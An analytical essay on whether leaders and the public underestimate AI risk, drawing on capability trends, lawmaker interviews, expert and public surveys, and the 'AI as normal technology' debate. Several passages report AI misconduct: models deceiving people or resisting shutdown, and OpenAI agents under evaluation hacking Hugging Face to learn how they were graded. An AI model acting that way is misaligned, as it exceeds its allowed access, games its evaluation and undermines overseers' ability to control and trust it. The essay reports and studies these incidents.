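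Records of real work inside AI companies give much lower figures. Naam estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolating from METR's chart gives task lengths 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. He also finds that real-world performance at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the chart predicts.

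But OpenAI's records also show that impressions of AI go out of date. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, completed 23% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in March, and 46% by October. An OpenAI researcher who gave up on the agents in March would have had a badly outdated view of them by October. So the argument about old impressions doesn't depend on METR's chart being right about real work, although without the chart it has no single figure such as eight.

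It is less clear that using AI more often would keep a leader up to date. A member who asked a chatbot for a recipe every month might notice little change, because the improvements that METR measures are mostly in programming. METR has found similar growth in other fields, though from very different starting points. Judgement has improved less visibly. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new tests of AI for its researchers, who found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Faisal reports that one recent model came close to the required standard on the design task, whereas every model a year earlier had clearly failed.

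### Insiders are surprised too

People who study AI for a living also underestimate its progress. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest 50% time horizon would rise from about five hours to about 24 by the end of the year. By early March, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her software forecasts had been much too conservative. She had given a one in five chance that the horizon would pass 40 hours. METR's November update put it at roughly a working week, though METR had changed its tasks by then.

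Later that year, after examining Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks, METR concluded that the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of its own successors. METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

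These mistakes weaken the argument that leaders underestimate progress because they are far from the technology, since fast change alone seems enough to cause such errors. Outsiders might still make larger errors than insiders. Researchers could check this by asking both groups to predict the same test results and comparing their accuracy a year later.

The Anthropic review also gives the claim some support. METR's evidence included scores for three internal models that were better than any the public had seen, and Anthropic removed much of METR's reasoning from the published report. A leader could use the newest public model every day and still miss the acceleration. In this case, though, the leader would need access to company data, which technical training or more practice with a chatbot would not provide.

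### Assumptions from software and institutions

People who are used to ordinary software may assume that someone programmed whatever an AI system does. García Martínez found that parliamentarians were very surprised to learn that when AI systems deceive people or resist shutdown, no engineer programmed them to. A leader who assumes that an engineer did will see the behavior as misconduct at one company, and may expect that an order to that company will solve the problem.

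García Martínez argues that a system does not have to be conscious or evil to scheme, although some people assume it does. On this account, the system only has to work out that its developers' intended strategy is not the best way to reach its own goal. Chess programs, a more familiar example, set traps for their opponents, and few people think they are conscious.

Correcting these two assumptions removes a bad reason for dismissing the warnings, but it does not show how often models deceive people outside experiments or how much harm they would do. A leader could also overcorrect and conclude that developers have no influence over what a model does.

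The belief that "the board will stop it" is harder to test because it is a prediction about how companies behave. García Martínez suggests asking whether boards always prevent harm, and says that most people quickly agree they don't. But someone can agree with that and still expect a board to stop a product that might kill the company's customers. A better question is whether a board would learn of the danger in time and act on it while competitors carried on.

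OpenAI's own figures are some evidence for both sides. The company's documented research effort on safety and alignment, the work of making AI do what people intend, grew by 77% between January and September 2026. Growth sped up after July, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI responded to a danger, as the parliamentarian would have expected, but the faster growth came after the break-in.

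### Few staff and little time

MPs in the UK typically have three to five staff, many of whom mostly deal with constituents' problems, according to García Martínez. Members of the devolved legislatures have two to four, and some members of the House of Lords have none. Most of the staff she met said they wanted to learn more about AI, but they often lacked the time. An MP may have to vote on housing, health and defence in the same month, which leaves less time to read a technical paper on AI.

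Companies have more resources. Several of the people García Martínez met, especially MPs and their staff, said that technology firms often lobby them about the benefits of AI. She also cites a count of 299 US federal lobbyists who worked for Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet or Amazon in 2024. That count is too high as a measure of AI lobbying, because 216 of the lobbyists worked for Alphabet and Amazon, which have plenty of other business with the government.

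Lawmakers hear warnings from companies as well as reassurance. To persuade lawmakers that the danger is real, ControlAI points to the chief executives who signed the extinction statement. Some lawmakers reply that the executives are exaggerating to attract investment. A busy office may therefore hear companies both promise prosperity and warn of extinction, and have nobody with time to work out how much of either to believe.

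A shortage of staff could also make a leader worry too much, because an office that cannot check a company's promises cannot check an advocate's warnings either. After a single briefing of about 45 minutes, a lawmaker may repeat a claim about human extinction that nobody in the office has examined.

This explanation fits ordinary members of parliament better than ministers, who have departments to advise them. Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, told the Munich Security Conference in 2025 that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic". If other ministers think the risk is small, a lack of staff is probably less of a reason for them than for ordinary members.

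### From capability to danger

These explanations all concern what leaders know about AI. The claim also requires that leaders who learned more would think AI more dangerous, and some might not.

Karnofsky argues that if AI may soon be able to do almost anything a person can do, it may soon be able to do many harmful things that nobody can observe today. His examples are automated cyberattacks and the spread of expertise in chemical and biological weapons. By the time researchers understand these risks thoroughly, it could be too late. This is a good reason to take more possibilities seriously. But the same abilities can help defenders, and a longer time horizon does not show whether people can still direct or shut down a model.

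Marcus's point about reliability matters more for some dangers than for others. A plan that a single mistake would expose needs far more reliability than an attempt to break into a computer system, where the attacker can keep trying and needs to succeed only once. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, ten attempts would produce at least one success 99.9% of the time. Real attempts are not so independent. On tasks close to GPT-5's horizon, METR found that the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and gave mixed results on the rest. Even with unlimited attempts, it might complete only about two-thirds of those tasks.

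A leader can also become much more impressed by AI's abilities and worry about something other than catastrophe. Ken Griffin, who runs the investment firm Citadel, had dismissed much of the excitement about AI as overblown. According to a Banyan Hill newsletter, he then watched AI agents at his firm do research in hours or days that had taken highly educated teams weeks or months, and went home "fairly depressed". The newsletter describes him as troubled about skilled work and doesn't suggest that he had begun to fear human extinction.

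Learning more could make other leaders calmer. Someone who has seen only the headlines about exponential growth may expect AI to replace researchers within months. In OpenAI's figures, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks involving monitoring training runs but only 25% of those involving writing code for the systems that run its models. Naam studied data of this kind closely and concluded that the charts used to predict imminent superintelligence are badly misleading. Mowshowitz has followed the same developments and thinks that if AI begins to improve itself as quickly as METR's review suggests, it will probably kill everyone. Both discuss that review, and both know far more about AI than most ministers. They disagree partly about whether progress on tasks that a computer can check will carry over to research that needs judgement.

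## The view that alarm does not come from technical knowledge

Naam and Mowshowitz drew opposite conclusions from much the same evidence, but they are only two people. If technical knowledge made people fear human extinction, the fear should be common among AI researchers. But when O'Donovan and colleagues asked AI researchers in the summer of 2024 what worried them most, only about 3% named existential risk. Other critics attribute the alarm to companies that profit from seeming powerful, or to a community that pays people to spread its views.

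### What worries AI researchers most

O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London took authors' names from 43,325 papers on arXiv, an online archive where scientists post papers before journals publish them. The papers dated from January 2020 to February 2024 and covered artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer vision and language. The team emailed 99,516 of the 165,226 authors, picked at random, and 7.6% started the survey. After removing responses that were incomplete or lacked consent, the team had 4,260, about 4% of the number emailed.

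Of these respondents, 77% worked in universities or research organisations, 71% had a PhD and 81% were men. They worked in at least 92 countries, with a quarter in the United States. The survey was only in English, and people who already cared about its subject were probably more likely to answer.

One question had no list of options: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted the 3,718 answers into 51 categories by hand and put some answers into two or three of them. These are the eight most common worries, with three others for comparison:

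| Worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse (incorrect or inappropriate use) | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Loss of jobs | 7.1% |
| Public misunderstanding of AI | 5.4% |
| General effects on society | 5.2% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Nothing | 1.4% |

More researchers complained about hype than about existential risk. One who feared malicious use said they weren't concerned about superintelligence going rogue, because people could do plenty of harm with far more "stupid" AI. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam writes that she spent a summer reading the answers as the main coder. She found the researchers' concerns much more varied and immediate than the talk of extinction had suggested.

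O'Donovan and colleagues expected researchers and the public to have very different opinions. They repeated some questions from a 2023 survey of the UK public by the Office for National Statistics and found that the two groups differed most about AI's benefits:

| | AI researchers | UK public |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits outweigh or equal the risks | 87% | 57% |
| Risks outweigh the benefits | 9% | 28% |
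| AI will not have a positive impact on people's lives | Under 1% | 36% |

When they chose harms from a list, the public and the researchers had the same top three: disinformation, the use of people's data without consent, and cybercrime. The public's fourth choice was worse customer service, and the researchers' was less social contact. The comparison is rough because the researchers came from all over the world, although those based in the UK gave similar answers to the rest. A British minister who worries about cybercrime and seldom thinks about extinction has much the same priorities as a typical AI researcher, at least as of 2024, so it would be odd to blame those priorities on a lack of technical training.

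### What the 3% leaves out

The question measured priority, not probability. A researcher who thinks AI has a 10% chance of causing extinction, but is certain it will flood the next election with lies, might well write "misinformation". The result is therefore compatible with a survey in which Katja Grace and colleagues asked 1,580 AI researchers for a probability. Over half gave at least 10% to extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, according to *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten.

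The categories also split up worries that belong together. O'Donovan and colleagues counted existential risk separately from "alignment and control", "advanced AI" (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%). The five categories add up to 12%, which is more than malicious use, but the true share is somewhere between 4% and 12% because a single answer could count in several categories. Some of these answers may not have been about catastrophe. One person in the "advanced AI" category wrote only that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most mental work, was "the most interesting one".

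Some fears of catastrophe probably fall under other categories too. A researcher who feared terrorists would use AI to design a pathogen would presumably count under malicious use, and Karanam says few respondents specified the kind of misuse they had in mind. So the survey can't show how many researchers fear a catastrophe. But even if the right figure is 12%, nearly nine in ten named something else.

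The respondents also answered before OpenAI released o1 and two years before its agents broke into Hugging Face. In 2024, worries about AI agents escaping from a test were speculative. Researchers might answer differently now, though such an incident could add to worries about cybercrime as easily as to worries about extinction.

A defender of the claim about leaders could reply that most of these researchers are not close enough to the technology. They include academics who apply AI in other sciences and social scientists who study its uses, while people who warn about extinction are often thinking of the few companies that build the most powerful models. In Karanam's account, the share naming existential risk was about the same in industry as in academia, which counts against this reply, although "industry" includes many firms that don't build such models.

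Researchers' expectations about what AI would become made more difference. Just over half (51%) agreed that AGI is inevitable, and 24% disagreed. Those who thought it inevitable were more likely to worry about existential risk and alignment (5%, compared with 1% of those who did not) and less likely to worry about hype (2%, compared with 10%). They were also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. A minister convinced by a briefing that very powerful AI was coming might worry more about extinction and still want faster development.

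O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology", a phrase from Narayanan and Kapoor. That goes a little further than the researchers' answers, because a person can worry most about fraud this year and still expect something very abnormal later.

### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so they don't mean that AI is unimportant when they call it normal. In their original essay, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, "normal" is a description of AI today, a prediction about the foreseeable future and advice on how to treat it. They oppose thinking of AI as a separate species with its own plans, and they think people can stay in control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

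The argument depends on the steps between a new ability and its effects. Researchers first invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies then build it into products, and people and organisations decide whether to use them. A model that reads X-rays better than a radiologist changes nothing in a hospital until a company has built it into a product, a regulator has approved it, the hospital has bought it and the staff have changed how they work. Each step takes time, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect the whole process to take decades. The process also gives governments and employers several chances to step in.

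If they are right, technical knowledge is less useful for judging danger than it seems. AI researchers know most about inventing methods, while much of the harm depends on firms, courts, regulators and users. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, give the example of Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who in 2021 published a forecast of the years to 2026. They call his predictions about the technology "eerily accurate", but say his predictions about its social effects mostly pointed in the wrong direction, which he conceded. They add that most observers were surprised when chatbots harmed some users' mental health, and that many had expected AI to be used to manipulate elections, which had not happened.

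One forecaster's record is weak evidence, and knowing a lot about society may not help with prediction either. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that nobody can predict AI's social effects three to five years ahead. That makes it hard to be confident about whether there will be a disaster.

The argument about slow adoption also applies better to jobs than to attacks. The journalist Derek Thompson accepts it for jobs but thinks the dangers of cyberattacks and biological weapons could justify extraordinary government action. In their reply to him, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor agree that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt anything. Their argument about misuse depends instead on whether a new ability helps attackers more than defenders and how well society can prepare. They want governments to invest in "resilience",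 which means spreading defences across society so that no single failure is fatal. They call the alternative, keeping dangerous models out of the wrong hands, "brittle" because it depends on one barrier.

The AI Futures Project rejects almost every step of the argument. It expects advanced AI to spread quickly and denies that there are strict limits on the speed of progress. It also doubts that people can rely on controlling systems whose goals they have failed to align with their own, and it objects to setting some risks aside as "speculative". The two sides nevertheless wrote a joint article for Asterisk in November 2025, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. In it, the AI Futures Project, whose scenario *AI 2027* describes rapid progress, says it expects AI to transform the world radically within a decade, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect gradual economic growth.

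A leader could accept much of the normal technology thesis and still worry about extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor say they are describing the median outcome and have not tried to put probabilities on others, whereas warnings about extinction usually concern a less likely but far worse outcome. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan lists existential threats among the "valid things to worry about" and says he is glad that people research them.

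### What changed in 2026

The attack on Hugging Face was awkward for the thesis. Narayanan and Kapoor had written in their 2025 guide that AI's risks arise when people deploy it, not when they develop it, but the OpenAI agents were being evaluated at the time. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) reports that hundreds of them got access to the internet and hacked Hugging Face to find out how they were being graded.

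In the same essay, Kapoor and Narayanan admit that they paid too little attention to dangers during development and testing, and were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also say they gave too little weight to how uneven AI's abilities are, which led them to underestimate how quickly it could improve in a particular field such as hacking. They now think that AI may soon make widespread cyberattacks possible and that governments should act urgently.

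Kapoor and Narayanan did not change their minds about extinction. Many AI safety researchers took the incidents as a sign that AI systems will become harder to align as they learn to hide their reasoning, while many computer security specialists blamed only the companies' carelessness. Kapoor and Narayanan mostly agree with the security specialists, and say that known methods of control would have prevented the attack. But they don't think those methods will be enough for more capable agents unless companies invest much more in them.

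They also think the episode supports their expectation that danger will grow gradually. The agents were bad at hiding their actions, so people found out while the harm was still small, and reacted strongly. This is reassuring only if people can keep catching such behaviour early. A more capable agent might hide its actions better, and these failures can't show what would happen then.

New technical evidence did alarm two well-informed sceptics, but about cyberattacks and corporate carelessness. A minister who studied the Hugging Face attack closely could reasonably come away with the same worries. An advocate who wanted the minister to worry about extinction might then wrongly conclude that the minister had failed to understand.

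### Who gains from the warnings

Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher who founded the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, thinks the warnings are mostly a business tactic. In NDTV Profit's *'A Ridiculous Statement For Any Business To Make'* (2026), he says companies that talk about the end of the world get publicity and persuade investors that their technology is powerful. He also accuses them of seeking regulation that would shut out competitors. A company that has spent billions of dollars training a model loses business when someone else gives a similar one away, and frightened regulators might ban the free model.

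Other critics stress one or another of these motives. Serazio (2026) argues in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* that a warning of extinction also advertises extraordinary power. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, considers the companies' environmental damage a greater threat than rogue AI. Zeteo's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* repeats a common suspicion that predictions of doom are meant to raise the companies' value before they go public. ITWeb's *We need AI governance, not superintelligence hype* adds that firms that promise extraordinary abilities can present themselves as indispensable advisers on how governments should regulate them.

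These critics show that companies have something to gain from their warnings, but not that this is why they give them. Showing that would take evidence such as an internal memo or a former employee's account of the plan. The public record does show that the proposed remedies are small compared with the warnings. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* criticises Anthropic's chief executive for predicting a possible catastrophe for civilisation and then proposing to start with transparency laws. According to Zeteo, a bill that Anthropic has drafted would have regulators block a model only if it might kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage.

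Someone who suspects a sales pitch would expect a company to issue frightening warnings while proposing rules it could accept. But a frightened executive who thought Congress would pass nothing stronger might propose the same rules. The thresholds also don't fit the theory about competitors well, because it would be hard to ban a small company's free model under a rule that covers only very large harms. In September 2026, Amodei called on the whole industry to slow down. That would hurt Anthropic more than the rules would, although a company near the front might not mind if every company stopped where it was.

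### Warnings that cost something

*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* is the fullest reply to these critics. It says Amodei discussed the danger of superintelligence in 2013, years before he had a company to promote. It also points to experts with no company to promote, such as Bengio, and to people who gave up money to speak. Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, accused the industry of "gambling with our lives", and probably gave up millions. The essay describes Geoffrey Hinton as unaffiliated with any major AI company, which has been true only since he left Google in 2023 to warn the public.

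A warning is better evidence of sincerity when the speaker gives something up to make it. Suppose a legislator thinks a speaker is as likely to believe a warning as not. If 90% of executives who believed it would issue it, and 80% of those who didn't would issue it anyway because it attracts investors, then hearing it should raise the legislator's estimate that the speaker is sincere only from 50% to 53%. Now suppose 10% of employees who believed the warning would resign at great expense, compared with 1% of those who didn't. A resignation should raise the estimate from 50% to 91%. These numbers are invented, but the difference explains why companies' critics find the people who left harder to dismiss.

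Bode (2026), in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, points out that Coxon was 27 and had worked at Anthropic for only four months. This doesn't make Coxon's argument bad, but it does make him a weak example of someone alarmed by long experience with the technology. He may already have been worried when he arrived.

Companies can also profit from playing down danger. ITWeb notes that tobacco firms worked to weaken measures against smoking and that a large fossil fuel producer publicly contradicted its own climate projections. An AI company that wants to sell to hospitals and avoid lawsuits has similar reasons to be reassuring. The University College London survey provides some evidence of this influence. Researchers who worked for firms were more likely than others to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks, and they were no more likely to name existential risk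 as their greatest worry. Commercial interest does not seem to produce alarm among ordinary employees, though it might still influence what their chief executives say in public.

Some of the calmest experts have a financial interest in AI. LeCun runs an AI company worth $3 billion. Ng sells AI courses, and his business might suffer if prospective students decided the technology was too dangerous to work with. He compares AI to aircraft, which engineers made safe by repeatedly finding and fixing faults. The comparison is fair for faults that people survive, and it should be judged on that rather than on Ng's business interests.

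### Advocates and their employers

An organisation can also spread alarm without a product to sell. A donor who believes that AI may kill everyone can pay for research, surveys and staff who brief politicians. A lawmaker who meets García Martínez, for example, will hear a view that ControlAI already held, and she is unlikely to say that the danger is small. If enough organisations do this, politicians may judge how worried experts are in general by the number of worried visitors they receive.

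O'Donovan and colleagues have a similar complaint about research. They say that AI safety has put distant and speculative dangers ahead of immediate ones that affect some people more than others, and they cite work by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues on how the field formed a community. They also object to a 2023 survey that asked 2,778 AI researchers for the probability of extinction, partly because the organisation that ran it focuses on existential risk. Asking for a probability of extinction produces a figure that advocates can quote. In the same way, O'Donovan and colleagues, who study responsible innovation, asked about worries in general and got a figure of 3% that sceptics can quote.

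Karanam thinks the language of existential risk has spread from what she calls a "niche, Silicon Valley ideology" into mainstream thinking about AI. She infers this from the similar shares in industry and academia, and from the larger group who worried about alignment. But a survey carried out once can't show that anything spread. Academics may have picked up the idea from the companies, or both groups may have found the same arguments convincing. Ideas about climate change and smoking also spread among specialists before most people had heard of them.

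A salary doesn't show where a belief came from, either. Advocates may have chosen their jobs because they were already worried, in which case the money explains why they have time to visit legislators but not why they think AI is dangerous. People with calmer views have careers too; Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, advise policymakers and are turning their thesis into a book for 2027. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to them on the forum LessWrong, attributes their essay's popularity mainly to people wanting it to be true. Watters (2026) says in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk to educators, that calling AI "normal" is itself rhetoric.

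## Whether the public and officials see less risk than experts do

Whether the public sees less risk than experts do depends on the measure, so a fair comparison has to take one measure at a time. In the University College London survey, AI researchers were more positive about AI than the British public was, which seems to count against the idea that people far from the technology worry too little. Another survey, in 2026, asked how likely AI was to cause a major disaster by 2050, and the typical member of the public gave a probability just over half as high as the typical expert's. Both results can be right, because someone can expect AI to make daily life worse without expecting it to cause a disaster.

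### Benefits and harms in daily life

Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares the views of 5,410 US adults with those of 1,013 AI experts. Pew surveyed both groups in the summer and autumn of 2024.

| | US adults | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life | 51% | 15% |
| More excited than concerned | 11% | 47% |
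| AI is more likely to harm them personally than benefit them | 43% | 15% |
| AI is more likely to benefit them personally | 24% | 76% |
| Extremely or very concerned about AI eliminating jobs | 56% | 25% |
| Same, about loss of human connection | 57% | 37% |
| Same, about people getting inaccurate information | 66% | 70% |
| Same, about bias | 55% | 55% |

Differing proportions of men and women weakened many older comparisons of experts and the public, but they can't explain Pew's result. Among men, 11% of the experts were more concerned than excited, compared with 46% of the public. Among women, the figures were 24% and 55%.

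Part of the gap may come from what each group stands to gain or lose. Experts earn their living from AI, while an office worker may see it mainly as a threat to their job. Experts' trust in the industry may also depend on where they work. Of the experts at universities, 60% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies.

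Brauner and colleagues asked about risk and benefit separately. They wrote 71 short statements about what AI might do in the next ten years, such as "creates many jobs" and "considers humans as a threat", and gave a random 15 to each of 1,110 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts. Participants rated each development on six-point scales for how likely it was, how risky it would be for them personally, how useful it would be, and how good or bad it would be overall.

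Besides seeing less risk, the experts saw more benefit and gave risk less weight. When people judged whether a development was good or bad overall, risk counted half as much as benefit for the public and a third as much for the experts. So an expert and a lay person who agreed exactly on how risky and useful a development was could still disagree about whether to welcome it. The averages cover all 71 statements, though, and most people's views about AI in hospitals or offices are weak evidence of their views on an AI that treats humans as a threat.

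Small differences in wording can also change these results a lot. In Roy Morgan's *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves* (2025), a text-message survey from 2–4 October, 65% of Australians said AI creates more problems than it solves and 35% said the opposite. In the Safe AI Campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026), a few months later, 46% said AI's risks outweigh its benefits. Opinion probably didn't improve that much over one summer. Roy Morgan's two answers add up to 100%, so nobody was counted as unsure.

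### What AI can do, and how soon

People who see more harm in AI don't necessarily think it is more capable. Pew asked whether AI would do various jobs better than the people who do them now. Among experts, 51% thought it would be better at driving people around, compared with 19% of the public. The public's highest figure for any job was 26%, for medical diagnosis. The two groups were close on songwriting, at 16% of experts and 14% of the public. Brauner and colleagues found a similar difference in Germany, where experts thought the 71 developments were more likely to happen than the public did.

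The public therefore seems to expect less of AI than experts do, and to like it less. This gives some support to the view that people with less contact with the technology underestimate what it can do. It also suggests that many people who worry about AI have in mind a mediocre product used in the wrong place, such as a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, rather than a system too powerful to control.

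Experts also differ from the heads of AI companies on how fast AI will advance. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a three-year survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP. Its "experts" are a broad group. *Wave 2* (2025), which ran from 18 August to 15 September 2025, included 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 research staff at policy think tanks. It also included 1,022 members of the public and 58 superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting events.

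*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that most of the panel's forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' claims that superintelligence is imminent. The experts also disagreed widely. About half of the variation in their forecasts came from differences between experts, and half from each expert's own uncertainty. The typical expert on the panel doubted Amodei's timetable, so a legislator's doubts about it in 2025 were not a sign of ignorance of expert opinion.

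Expert opinion has since moved towards the companies'. Panel members rate how important AI will be on a scale that includes "technology of the decade" and "technology of the century". The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* reports that, among experts who answered both the first and eighth waves, the share who thought "technology of the century" the most likely level rose from 38% to 53%. A minister who still held the average expert's view from the first wave would therefore have somewhat underestimated AI's importance by the standard of experts in the eighth.

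One of the panel's best-known questions described slow, moderate and rapid progress, and asked what percentage of panel members would, in December 2030, choose each description as the closest to reality. The institute first reported the answers as the probability of each scenario, but they were forecasts of what panel members would choose. Someone certain that progress would be slow could still answer 20% for "rapid" if they expected a fifth of the panel to choose that description by mistake. After readers pointed this out, the institute revised its report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*.

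### The chance of a disaster

The ninth wave of the panel, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, provides the most direct test of whether outsiders see less risk, because experts, superforecasters and the public all answered the same question. The question was how likely AI was to cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median answers as 35% among the public, 62% among experts and 70% among superforecasters.

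People who think outsiders underestimate AI would predict this result, but it doesn't show that technical knowledge caused the difference. The highest figure came from superforecasters, who earn that title by predicting events, not by building AI. They may have been better at noticing how low the threshold was. Many single air crashes kill more than fifty people, and 24 years is a long time. The forecasters most often expected such an event to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, neither of which requires an AI to escape human control.

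When the institute raised the threshold to a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, the experts' estimates fell sharply. The median expert put the chance of AI causing such a catastrophe at 0.08% by 2030 and 2% by 2100 if AI improves slowly through 2030. With rapid improvement, the estimates were 1% and 10%.

Surveys about extinction give a different picture of the public. The typical American is more pessimistic than the typical AI researcher, according to separate polls of each. Rethink Priorities found that US respondents' median estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was around 15%, though the most common single answer was about 1%. The campaign group PauseAI collects results from other groups in *Polls and surveys*. Here they are beside the estimates from the 2022 forecasting tournament:

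| Group | Estimate | Of what |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.38% (median) | Extinction from AI by 2100 |
| AI experts, 2022 | 3% (median) | Extinction from AI by 2100 |
| AI researchers, AI Impacts survey, 2022 | 5% (median), 14% (mean) | "Really bad outcomes (such as human extinction)" |
| UK public, Public First poll | 9% | Extinction because of AI |
| US public, Rethink Priorities | About 15% (median) | Extinction from AI by 2100 |
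| AI safety researchers, Alignment Forum survey | 30% (median) | Existential risk from AI that doesn't do what the people deploying it intended |

The public sees a higher risk of extinction from AI than AI researchers do, but a lower risk than AI safety researchers do, so whether outsiders see less risk than experts depends on which experts you ask.

These figures are only roughly comparable. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, which O'Donovan and colleagues criticised, the average ranged from 14% to 19.4% depending on the wording of the question. Answers from the public are also harder to interpret, since people seldom have to distinguish 1% from 0.1%, and some may say 50% when they mean they have no idea. The gap between the most common American answer and the median suggests a large minority gave very high numbers.

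Taken with the 2026 survey, the extinction polls suggest that the public considers an AI disaster less likely than experts do, but more likely to cause human extinction if it happens. This is a guess, because the surveys covered different people and set different deadlines for the disaster. The reason may be that many people have seen films about killer robots, while few have thought about a software error in a power grid.

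### A panel of risk specialists

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, June 2026) reports much more alarming expert estimates. The researchers recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and ran three rounds of a Delphi survey between September and November 2025. In a Delphi survey, experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own.

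The experts considered 24 kinds of risk. For each one they knew about, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this twice, first assuming that governments and companies take no further measures against AI risks, then assuming that both make cost-effective efforts. Without new measures, the average probability of catastrophic harm was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. It was highest, at 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deceiving people or copying itself. With new measures, that figure fell to 12%, and five risks stayed above 10%.

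"Catastrophic" covered more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage on a similar scale to things like democracy and privacy. Michael Noetel, one of the study's leaders, included all three in his summary for UQ News (2026), but a reader could easily remember only the million deaths. An expert who gave a 15% probability to catastrophic harm from false information might have been thinking of expensive fraud. Saeri and colleagues also point out that the 18 probabilities can't be added together, because one disaster could count under several headings.

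The panel's makeup matters even more. Saeri and colleagues defined an expert as someone with substantial knowledge of identifying, assessing or addressing harms from AI. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* lists corporate risk managers, professors and staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes among its experts. Of the people whose invitations the team could track, 20% took part. Each expert rated only the risks in their own field, which may have been the ones that concerned them most. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge all this and say the panel may be more worried than AI experts in general.

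An average can also be much higher than the typical estimate. If nine experts say 2% and one says 90%, the mean is 10.8%. The report says the experts disagreed most about the probability of the catastrophic level.

The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a 25% chance that AI would kill 50 people or cause $100 billion of damage by 2031. If that figure assumes that such an event happens by 2050, the overall chance is about 15%. The Delphi panel gave a nearly equal or higher probability to a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities alone, even though its threshold was a million deaths rather than 50. Saeri and colleagues considered a wider list of harms and reported mean estimates, which may explain some of the difference. Even so, the two groups of experts seem to differ from each other about as much as experts differ from the public.

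The Delphi study did not survey lay people, so it can't show whether they see less risk than experts do. It has still been used to argue that they do.

### Is AI 4,000 times riskier than flying?

*Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports that 94% of 933 Australians surveyed expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial flights, which kill about 150 people a year. Noetel writes that expert assessments put the risk from AI at least 4,000 times higher than that of flying, and that AI experts put it 30,000 times higher. He likens the lower figure to five Dreamliners crashing every day.

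The article doesn't show the calculation, but estimates from the 2022 forecasting tournament reproduce both numbers. Rose Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, describes how 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part. The lower figure probably comes from steps like these:

1. The superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%. Multiplied by 8 billion people, that is about 30 million expected deaths.
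2. They put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity at about 2%. Multiplied by 800 million people, that is another 16 million.
3. The total is 46 million deaths over 75 years, or about 620,000 a year.
4. Dividing by aviation's 150 deaths a year gives about 4,100.

The experts' estimates of 3% and 12% give 4.5 million deaths a year, 30,000 times aviation's total. A toll of 620,000 deaths a year is about 1,700 a day, enough to fill five large airliners. If this is the method, it counts extinction twice, because extinction is also a catastrophe. Correcting that only lowers 4,100 to about 3,900.

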